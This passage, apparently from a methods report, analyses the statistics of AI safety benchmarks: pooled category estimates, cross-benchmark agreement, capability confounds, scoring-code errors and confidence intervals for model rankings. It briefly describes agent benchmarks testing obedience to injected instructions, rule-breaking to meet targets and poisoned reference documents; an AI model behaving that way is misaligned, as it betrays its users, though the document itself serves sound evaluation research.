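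Mixed models can also help with small harm categories if the analyst treats the categories as random effects. The model then assumes that a chatbot's unsafe rates in different categories come from a common distribution, and it pulls each category's estimate towards the overall rate. For roughly normal errors, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\hat p_c + (1-w)\,\bar p, \qquad w = \frac{\tau_c^2}{\tau_c^2 + s_c^2},$$

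where $\hat p_c$ is the observed rate in the category, $\bar p$ the overall rate, $\tau_c$ the standard deviation of true rates between categories, and $s_c$ the category's standard error. A large category mostly keeps its own rate, while a small one borrows heavily from the rest.

Suppose a chatbot's overall unsafe rate is 10%, and its true rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points. Using the overall rate to calculate the standard errors gives:

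| Result in the category | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 unsafe of 100 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0 unsafe of 25 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 10 unsafe of 25 | 40% | 22.3% |

The second row is a clear improvement, because 25 safe responses are not enough to conclude that a chatbot with a 10% unsafe rate elsewhere has a rate of exactly zero. Pooling also reduces the standard error for a category of 25 prompts from 6.0 points to 3.8.

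The last row is more worrying. Ten failures in 25 could be the first sign that a developer neglected one kind of harm, and pooling nearly halves the estimate. Pooling lowers the average error across many categories, but it understates unusually high failure rates, which are often what safety testers are looking for. It also depends on the categories being comparable. Stewart and colleagues found that copyright requests measure a largely separate ability, so a model's record on copyright shouldn't much affect its estimate for harassment.

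The analyst must also estimate $\tau_c$ from only seven HarmBench categories. One option is to use the single best-supported value. A fully Bayesian analysis instead averages over every plausible value, weighting each by how well it fits the data, which gives the pooled estimates wider intervals. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this approach as the more honest account of the uncertainty when data are limited.

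UK AISI has released open-source software for Bayesian regressions that evaluate models and their automated judges at the same time. If several judges label the same responses, the regression can include a term for each pairing of judge and model. The AILuminate experiment lacks this term, and estimating it would show whether changing the judge reorders the models or only shifts all their scores together.

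## Do different benchmarks agree on which models are safer?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested whether changing how responses are scored changes the ranking of models, which the AILuminate experiment couldn't show. They separated each of five benchmarks of harmful requests into a prompt set and a scoring protocol, meaning the judge, its instruction, the rating scale and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. They scored the responses to every prompt set under every protocol, for a total of 25 combinations.

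All five benchmarks base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI companies, which gives some reason to expect them to agree. The 13 open models were four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" ones (modified so that they rarely refuse), and six fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and every protocol scored that same response, so differences between protocols can't come from chance variation in the responses.

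### The same responses under five protocols

These are the average unsafe rates for one set of responses, the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts:

| Scoring protocol | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
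| HEx-PHI | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Much of this spread comes from differing definitions rather than error. For example, a response that explains in general terms how data breaches expose people could reasonably raise an ethical concern without containing specific harmful details. The ForbiddenQuestions protocol is harder to defend, because it flagged nearly everything on the other prompt sets too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model comparisons.

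Changing the protocol moved unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points across protocols with the prompts fixed, and 9.9 points across prompt sets with the protocol fixed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive, which seems right. The protocol mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and 13 coin tosses would give at least 8 heads 29% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each difference gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

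JailbreakBench's protocol had the steadiest rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with 13.9 for HarmEval's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold, but when a protocol flags few responses, its rate also has less room to vary. JailbreakBench's protocol flagged 20% of responses to its own benchmark's prompts, and HarmEval's flagged 57% of responses to its own. Each standard deviation is therefore roughly a quarter of the corresponding rate, so the strict protocol is no steadier than HarmEval's relative to how much it flags.

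### Which models keep their places

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompt set and protocol.

Gemma 2 ranked among the three safest models on every benchmark, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved much more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with 3.7 if the ranks had been random. A finance model from WiroAI spanned nine of the 13 positions, so its rank depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. Two other fine-tuned models spanned six positions each.

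Some of this movement is unavoidable. Models in the middle of the ranking have close competitors on both sides, so a small change in a model's unsafe rate can move it several places. Ranks alone don't show whether the WiroAI model's unsafe rate changed by 3 points or by 30. Still, a buyer is more likely to be choosing between models in the middle than between Gemma and a model modified to stop refusing.

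Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper that scored the same attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Changing a benchmark's prompts can have very little effect on its rankings if everything else stays the same. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety, security and privacy, regenerated its safety portion using a stronger group of models to steer the process. The old steering group refused 58.6% of items on average and the new one 76.8%, yet the two versions ranked the tested models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93, which means the order differed for roughly 4% of pairs of models. Rankings from different teams' benchmarks can differ for many more reasons, including different prompt writers and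 protocols.

### Does a fraud score measure fraud?

Benchmarks can agree on an overall ranking even if their category scores don't measure the categories they name. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod test to check for this problem. Suppose a school assesses mathematics and history, each by a written exam and by a teacher's rating. The teacher's mathematics ratings should agree more closely with the mathematics exam results than with the same teacher's history ratings. If they don't, the ratings may mostly reflect which pupils the teacher likes.

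Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated harm categories as the subjects and benchmarks as the methods. Let $R_{hb}$ be the ranking of the models on category $h$ of benchmark $b$, and let $\rho$ be Spearman's rank correlation. For each category they computed

$$C_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{b \neq b'}\ \rho(R_{hb}, R_{hb'}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{b,\ h' \neq h}\ \rho(R_{hb}, R_{h'b}).$$

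The convergent correlation $C_h$ measures agreement between benchmarks on the same harm. The discriminant correlation $D_h$ measures agreement between different harms on the same benchmark. A harm category passes if $C_h$ is larger than $D_h$.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
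| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

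Four of the ten categories pass, all by small margins. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that benchmarks agree better on concrete harms such as fraud than on context-dependent harms such as privacy. The bottom three rows support this fairly well. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark predicts its privacy rank on another poorly, and predicts its rank on unrelated harms within the same benchmark much better.

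The passes are weaker evidence than they look, because even for fraud the two correlations are nearly equal. A fraud ranking therefore adds little information to the rankings for other harms. Most of these categories could simply be measuring a model's general willingness to comply.

The choice of models also inflates both columns. Suppose every benchmark ranks the same model first and the same two models in the bottom two places, but orders the other ten at random. The average rank correlation between two such rankings would be 0.54. A correlation of 0.8 is higher than that, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be for 13 similar models.

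### How certain are the margins?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory and give no confidence intervals for the margins. To give a rough idea of their width, a single rank correlation of 0.84 between two benchmarks would have a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.95 if the 13 models were unrelated. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks narrows this somewhat, but every pair uses the same 13 models. The models also aren't unrelated, since nine of them are modified versions of existing ones. Margins of 0.003 to 0.029 in either direction are therefore too small to sort categories into passes and failures.

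The privacy result is harder to dismiss, even though a single correlation of 0.29 across 13 models is compatible with anything from −0.34 to 0.74. Three categories have gaps of a similar size, and too few prompts can't easily explain them. Random noise prevents a score from correlating with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. Privacy scores correlate at 0.685 with other categories on the same benchmark, so their reliability should be at least $0.685^2$, or 0.47. If two benchmarks agreed perfectly about privacy apart from this noise, their scores would correlate at about 0.47 or more, well above the observed 0.29. Resampling the models would be a better check than this approximation.

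The benchmarks' "privacy" categories may cover different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by label, and they warn that prompts with the same label may concern different things. When they read the prompts on which the protocols disagreed most, they found recurring gray areas. Some prompts asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, which a model can answer with an explanation or with instructions. Others asked how a person might react to the secret collection of their travel history, and only some protocols treated discussing the ethics as unsafe.

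The published correlations don't show whether benchmarks disagree because their prompts differ or because their scoring does. Recomputing the convergent correlation for privacy, now near 0.3, with a single scoring protocol would help separate the two. If it rose to 0.8, a common scoring rule could make privacy rankings comparable, but if it barely changed, the prompt sets would be testing different behavior.

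### Do the prompts belong in their category?

A simpler check is to read the prompts alongside the policy they are supposed to violate. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for the ten "political activities" prompts among the 160 that Chu and colleagues used to compare attacks. The OpenAI policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials tailored to particular demographic groups. The reviewers judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven.

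The clear case was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Many of the others were questions about whether the model *could* do something, such as write talking points for a speech, and didn't name a candidate or a policy. A model might reasonably say yes and ask for more detail, and Llama 3 did something similar when asked to help produce social media posts for a campaign. One request for campaign emails didn't specify that the campaign was political, and part of Llama 3's answer was about a company's marketing.

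These prompts could produce a badly misleading ranking. If a judge counts any helpful answer as unsafe, a model that refuses the one clear violation and answers the other nine prompts scores 90% unsafe, while a model that answers only the clear violation scores 10%. Llama 3 refused the clear violation in the example outputs the reviewers checked.

Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on them. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading. The review covers only ten prompts, and other readers might classify the borderline ones differently. But seven of the ten are borderline, so the score depends mostly on how the judge classifies them.

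Comparing categories is also a problem because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across harms. A model may get easy prompts on adult content and very hard ones on hate, so a higher unsafe rate for one category may only mean that its prompts were harder to refuse.

### A wider set of benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers intended to measure, then dropped eight because the models' scores were too close together or distorted by formatting problems. Benchmarks in the same group ranked models fairly consistently for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, but correlations between their rankings were often near or below zero for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content.

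This seems to contradict the factor analysis of safety benchmarks, which found close agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Format probably explains part of the difference. The refusal group includes a multiple-choice benchmark, and its ranking was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with open answers.

Desai and colleagues tested whether sharing a format makes benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal correlate more strongly. Their regression predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a subject and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, open answers matched to a key, and open answers scored by a judge model), the coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for subject. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, scored by a judge model or not,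 the coefficient for format was 0.53 and subject no longer had a positive effect. The effects of format and subject are hard to separate completely, because refusal benchmarks tend to use judge models and reasoning benchmarks tend not to.

They found a similar pattern within bias. Rankings on gender and race from one benchmark agreed more than rankings on gender from two benchmarks. If "gender bias" were one measurable trait, the reverse should be true. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found much the same for privacy in their experiment.

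Low agreement doesn't prove that any of these benchmarks is bad. Desai and colleagues say that a concept such as bias may have several legitimate dimensions. If so, two good benchmarks could measure different dimensions, and it would be a mistake to treat their scores as interchangeable.

Safety benchmarks for agents can disagree about which models are safer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 did very well on AgentHarm but failed every AgentDojo case.

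Li and colleagues summarized the agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. They got 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. For $m$ rankings without ties, $W$ is related to the average Spearman correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs by

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

With four benchmarks, unrelated rankings would give a $W$ of 0.25 on average, and 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2. But the calculation covered the 11 models with complete results, and ten of them tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark contributed almost nothing. The result mostly reflects the other three benchmarks, which there was little reason to expect to agree because each measures a different risk.

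Patterns can also appear by chance when so few models are compared. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent benchmarks with their official code and at first found what seemed to be a trade-off. Across seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognizing harmless records of agent behavior, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

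### Safety or general capability?

Two safety benchmarks can agree on which models are safer because scores on both rise with general capability, not because they measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

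The effect on agreement can be large. Suppose two safety benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation, which is what remains after adjusting for capability, is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}} = 0.02.$$

The two benchmarks would appear to confirm each other, although their only similarity was a tendency to favor more capable models.

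Later tests suggest that the problem is real but depends on the benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must choose who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, which may explain the link with reasoning benchmarks. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, tracked other over-refusal benchmarks much more closely than it tracked any capability that Desai and colleagues checked.

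Weak models can also look safer than capable ones. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but one of the lowest scores on a test of graduate-level science. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, though stronger models such as o3-mini also did well.

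Even the choice of metric can change how strongly a safety score correlates with capability. In R-Judge, models decide whether records of agent behavior are safe. On Wang and colleagues' panel, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly recognized. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and a combined score for knowledge and science was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60 for the larger group.

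A benchmark's scores can correlate with capability even if it measures safety, because the best-funded developers may build more capable models and also train them more carefully. The correlation is most worrying when it is clear from the questions how a capable model could score well without being any safer, as it is with BBQ.

### Running published benchmarks again

A direct replication would test the published models on the same benchmark again and compare the new ranking with the old one. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared format for evaluation results, came close to this by retesting three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, the general suite from which HELM Safety takes its name, and comparing each score with the official record. On one benchmark, the official run and the new one selected different examples, although both followed the same recipe. On another, the official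 records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. In a safety test, an empty answer would probably count as safe.

Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with HELM's. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four where the models' answers had to match a fixed format. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so this comparison can reveal gross errors but not whether close rankings repeat.

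Neither of these efforts was meant to repeat the HELM Safety ranking. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did run HELM Safety's software, but on 26 small models (up to 4 billion parameters) to see whether the tests suit models that small. Their results show how much a ranking can depend on one detail of the scoring.

HELM Safety scores a response 1 if it is safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if in between, then averages the scores. On HarmBench, the middle score can mean that a model neither complied nor clearly refused, and small models often do this by writing nonsense. Two judges both scored 16 of the models, and one judge, GPT-4o, gave the middle score to 55% of those models' HarmBench responses.

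Suppose model A refuses half of 100 requests and complies with the other half, while model B answers all of them with gibberish, which gets the middle score of 0.5. Both models average 0.5, but B gets a perfect score if the middle score counts as safe and zero if it counts as harmful. Shaik and colleagues re-ranked models under several such rules, using the same labels each time. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places out of 16. On SimpleSafetyTests, where only 6% of responses got the middle score, the average gap was less than one place.

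The second judge, a Llama model, reduced the average gap on HarmBench to 4.5 places, but it labelled 15.6% of the responses harmful, compared with 6.8% for GPT-4o. Ambiguous responses were much rarer among models with 7 billion or more parameters, at least on AIR-Bench, so the problem probably matters less for leading chatbots.

### When the scoring code changes

In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, the most thorough re-scoring of a leaderboard, Jiang (2026) audited VLA-Arena, which ranks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A model's safety score is its average cost, which rises when the robot touches an obstacle or knocks something over. In July 2026, VLA-Arena's developers rewrote the scoring code and labelled the change a bug fix that wouldn't break anything.

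Jiang tested the old code with a robot that never moved. The code reported a fall in 87% of the trials with teapots, and in all 1,950 trials with a set of 15 other objects. It was comparing each object's position with a stored reference that didn't match where the object had started. The new code reported no falls in 5,720 trials.

The false falls could change a ranking because the old code charged for them only when the robot completed its task. Jiang scored the same recordings of two models with both versions:

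| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost, old code | Average cost, new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

Under the old code, π0 looked less safe mainly because it succeeded more often. Without the penalty for falls, the gap between the models nearly disappeared. The recordings were identical, so only the scoring can explain the reversal.

Jiang doesn't treat the new ranking as the truth. The new code adds costs for contact at every step and also assigns costs to robots that fail, so it may penalize failure as the old code penalized success. The reversal was clear in only one group of tasks. In a second group, the false costs appeared as predicted, but the evidence didn't establish a reversal.

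Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 had scores that fit an arithmetic pattern produced by the old code. This doesn't prove that the old code produced those 26 scores, but it can't have produced the other four. The ranking may therefore combine results from two incompatible scoring rules.

The stationary robot is a simple test that evaluators of chatbots could copy. They could submit the same polite refusal to every prompt, and any unsafe label would be a false alarm. Submitting gibberish would show how the scoring treats models that fail to understand the prompts. Wang and colleagues did something similar for R-Judge by calculating the score of an imaginary model that labels every record unsafe. It would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 real models.

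Saved responses are just as useful when a chatbot benchmark changes its evaluator. AILuminate did this in version 1.2, so a difference between grades from before and after that version could come from the model or from the scoring. Running the new evaluator on the old responses would separate the two without querying the tested models again.

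## When can one model be ranked above another in a harm category?

A model's rank depends on the other models' responses as well as its own. Suppose a model's unsafe rate in some category is 10%, plus or minus one percentage point. If nine other models also have rates between 9% and 11%, the model could be the safest or the least safe of the ten. Testing only that model on more prompts won't settle its rank if the other models' rates remain uncertain.

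### Twenty-seven differences from nothing

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a table with twelve harm categories contains 540 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally safe in every category, and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 27 of them ($540 \times 0.05$) would look significant.

These false alarms come in clusters because a model with a lucky score looks better than several others at once. If scores are roughly normal and equally precise, ten equally safe models would show at least one "significant" difference in a single category about 63% of the time. If the 45 pairwise comparisons among them were independent, the figure would be 90%.

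Statisticians control these errors in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making even one false claim in a set of comparisons. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is never worse and often finds more. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts differences in that order for as long as

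$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05}{m-k+1},$$

then stops at the first failure.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls it by finding the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le 0.05k/m$ and accepting the differences with the $k$ smallest p-values. If it accepted 100 differences, we would expect up to about five to be false. This standard is sensible for a developer deciding which categories to investigate. A public ranking needs the stricter family-wise standard if a single wrong ordering could lose a company a contract.

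A stricter correction for multiple comparisons requires more prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of prompts needed for 80% power by 2.11. By the same formula, 540 comparisons need about 2.9 times as many prompts as a single comparison. In that paper's leaderboard data, the Benjamini-Hochberg method was less strict and didn't overturn any significant difference of more than 5 points.

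The right correction for multiple comparisons depends on how many comparisons the reader makes. A buyer who decided in advance to compare two particular models on fraud has made one comparison and needs no correction, but a journalist who scans the whole table for the most striking gap has made 540 comparisons and needs to correct for all of them.

### From differences to a range of ranks

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) developed a general way to put confidence intervals on ranks. Its examples are American neighborhoods and national school systems, but the method works for anything with estimated scores. For a safety ranking, it has three steps.

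First, estimate the difference in unsafe rate between every pair of models. Second, put an interval around each difference,

$$(\hat p_j - \hat p_k) \pm c \times \text{SE}_{jk},$$

with $c$ large enough that all the intervals contain the true differences at once in 95% of repetitions. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, a software package for the method, find $c$ by simulating sampling errors many times and recording the largest standardized error in each simulation. For ten equally precise models, $c$ is about 3.16 instead of the usual 1.96. Third, count. If $S_j$ models are clearly safer than model $j$ and $W_j$ are clearly less safe, then with $M$ models

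$$1 + S_j \;\le\; \text{rank of } j \;\le\; M - W_j.$$

In one of Mogstad and colleagues' examples, Trenton ranks third of five areas for children's upward mobility. One area is clearly better and one is clearly worse. The other two can't be reliably ranked against Trenton, one because its estimate is nearly the same and the other because its standard error is five times as large. Trenton could therefore rank second, third or fourth, and part of that uncertainty comes from another area's imprecise estimate.

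A marginal interval is right 95% of the time for one model chosen in advance, which suits a developer who only cares about its own product. A published ranking needs simultaneous intervals, which are right for every model at once 95% of the time. The method can also list every model that might be among the best two or three, which is often what a buyer wants.

One hundred questions may not be enough to rank models. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) computed marginal rank intervals for 15 models on subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using 100 questions per subject. The models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but almost all were indistinguishable in virology. When they pooled 57 subjects and 100 wordings and treated every answer as a separate observation, nearly all the uncertainty disappeared, but that analysis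 only supports claims about those questions and wordings. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, the models' intervals overlapped again.

With enough prompts, even differences too small to matter become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest ranking one model above another only if the evidence shows a gap larger than an indifference margin of, say, 2 points. A margin would be useful on a benchmark the size of AILuminate, but it should be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

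### Why resampled ranks can mislead

One shortcut is to bootstrap the ranks by resampling the prompts many times, ranking the models each time, and reporting the range that covers 95% of each model's ranks. PISA, the international school survey, has reported ranges of ranks based on a similar procedure.

The shortcut fails when models are close, because every resample starts from the observed scores, which already include luck. If ten equally safe models have independent scores, the best and worst observed scores will typically be about 3.1 standard errors apart by chance alone. With a gap that size, the model with the best score would beat the one with the worst in more than 98% of resamples.

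Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* that when true values are tied, a larger sample doesn't stop chance gaps from looking real in the bootstrap. The observed gaps shrink as the sample grows, but the noise in the resamples shrinks with them. Drawing smaller resamples helps, but the analyst has to choose how small. Mogstad and colleagues show that the probability of a bootstrap interval containing the true rank falls towards zero as the number of tied competitors grows.

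In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Intervals built from corrected pairwise tests contained the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties. Bootstrapped ranks are therefore least reliable when models are closely matched, which is when people most want a ranking.

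### Five models in one category

Suppose five imaginary models answer the same 100 fraud prompts, and the judge labels 3 responses from model A unsafe, 5 from B, 12 from C, 15 from D and 30 from E. A league table would rank them from A to E. The first calculation counts only sampling error, and it assumes that:

- the prompts are independent random draws from the population of fraud requests that we care about, with no near-duplicates;
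- each model answers each prompt once, under the same conditions;
- the judge is always right;
- the evaluator chose the models, the category and the number of prompts in advance, and looks at the results once;
- the ten comparisons in this category are the only ones of interest.

For each pair of models, the table shows how many prompts only one of them failed. The first p-value comes from McNemar's exact test, which is calculated as if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model. The last column also accounts for uncertainty about the judge, as explained below.

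| Pair | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | p, sampling only | p, judge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1 | 28 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| B and E | 1 | 26 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| C and E | 2 | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| D and E | 3 | 18 | 0.0015 | 0.0053 |
| A and D | 1 | 13 | 0.0018 | 0.0105 |
| A and C | 1 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| B and D | 2 | 12 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
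| B and C | 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.090 |
| C and D | 4 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Without any correction, eight of the ten differences are significant, and the models fall into three groups: A and B, then C and D, then E. The Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps all eight, although its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the tests are related. Holm's method keeps only five, because the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.0018, is below its limit of $0.05/6 = 0.0083$, but the sixth, 0.012, is above its limit of $0.05/5 = 0.01$. Under Holm's method, the evidence supports only two claims, that E is less safe than all the others and that A is safer than D. The result is the same when "A is safer" and "D is safer" are treated as separate hypotheses, which guards against naming the wrong model as the safer one.

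We can turn these claims into tiers using the definition in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026). A model goes in tier 1 if no other model is clearly better than it. Otherwise, it goes one tier below the lowest-placed model that is clearly better than it.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Ranks, sampling only | Tier | Ranks, judge added | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
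| B | 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| D | 15 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Models in different tiers aren't always clearly different. B is in tier 1 and D in tier 2, but the data don't clearly separate them. D is in the lower tier only because A beat it. No set of tiers can fully represent the pairwise results, because two models can be clearly different from each other even when neither can be told apart from a third. Models in the same tier may also differ a good deal, as A and C probably do.

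If this category were one of twelve, the family would contain 120 comparisons. In the worst case, where no other category showed a significant difference, only A, B and C would still be clearly safer than E, and E would rank fourth or fifth.

### Adding the judge

For the second calculation, we assume that any of several judges would have been equally acceptable, and that each is slightly more lenient toward some models than others. We treat this bias as normally distributed and independent across models, with a known standard deviation of 2 points for each model. Errors that shift all five scores equally cancel out in the differences between scores.

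A difference between two models now includes two doses of favoritism, which add $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to its variance in squared percentage points. With 100 prompts, the sampling variance for equally safe models is simply the number of prompts on which the two disagree. For A and D, this gives

$$z = \frac{15-3}{\sqrt{14+8}} = 2.56,$$

and a p-value of 0.0105, which is above Holm's limit of 0.0083. A's advantage over D is no longer clear, and the five models collapse into two tiers. All the evidence now supports is that E is the least safe. The normal approximation is slightly less cautious than the exact test (the last two p-values in the table actually fall), so the approximation isn't responsible for the loss.

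Adding prompts would help only up to a point, because it would not reduce the 8 that comes from the judge. Averaging the labels of three judges would cut that to about 2.7, and if the scores stayed the same, A would again be clearly safer than D. In a real evaluation, the 2 points would have to be estimated from an experiment with several judges or from human labels for each model, and that estimate would be uncertain too.

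This prompt set is too small to rank C and D against each other. If their 3-point gap and 11% disagreement rate are real, then even with a perfect judge, detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 950 prompts for that comparison alone, or about 1,600 with a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons.

Rank intervals that assume a single look at the results can also be wrong too often when someone checks repeatedly. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked their rankings 200 times as results came in. Rank intervals with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Their method keeps the error rate below 5% however often anyone looks, if the evaluator fixes the set of models in advance and runs the prompts in random order. Public leaderboards that keep adding models don't meet the first condition.

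### Thirty categories with 155 cases

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents behave unsafely when someone has tampered with the files and instructions around a harmless task. The benchmark has 155 cases in 30 categories, with four to seven in each. A program written for each case checks the agent's output for evidence of the unsafe behavior, which avoids the problems of a judge model.

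No pair of systems can be ranked reliably in any of the 30 categories. Twenty categories have only four or five cases, too few for a difference to be significant at the 5% level even if one system does better on every case. With seven cases the smallest possible p-value is 0.016, but the nine tested systems make 36 pairs, so the Holm correction sets the first threshold at 0.0014. Meeting it would take at least 11 cases on which the two systems disagreed, all favoring the same system.

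The researchers handle this well by giving exact counts for each category and describing category results as "observed-pattern diagnostics" and not "statistically precise rankings between categories". Their caution is about comparing which kinds of attack work best, but the small counts also limit comparisons of which systems are safest. The caution comes from an experiment in which they ran one system three times on 60 cases, two per category. Successful attacks totaled 25, 25 and 29. In 27 of the 30 categories the count changed by at most one, but with only two cases, a change of one moves the category's rate by 50 percentage points.

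Across the nine systems, attacks that poisoned a collection of reference documents succeeded in 26 of 45 runs, while attacks that poisoned a model's training examples succeeded in none of 45. But each total comes from only five cases, each run on every system, so it is weak evidence of how five new cases would turn out.

The overall scores are more informative. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 failed 24 of the 155 cases, and the two next-best systems each failed about 52. That difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for 36 comparisons if the cases were independent, but many of them reuse the same 47 underlying tasks. The five highest failure rates are between 42% and 50%, too close to rank those systems with confidence from the published totals.

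### A grade, category scores, tiers or counts

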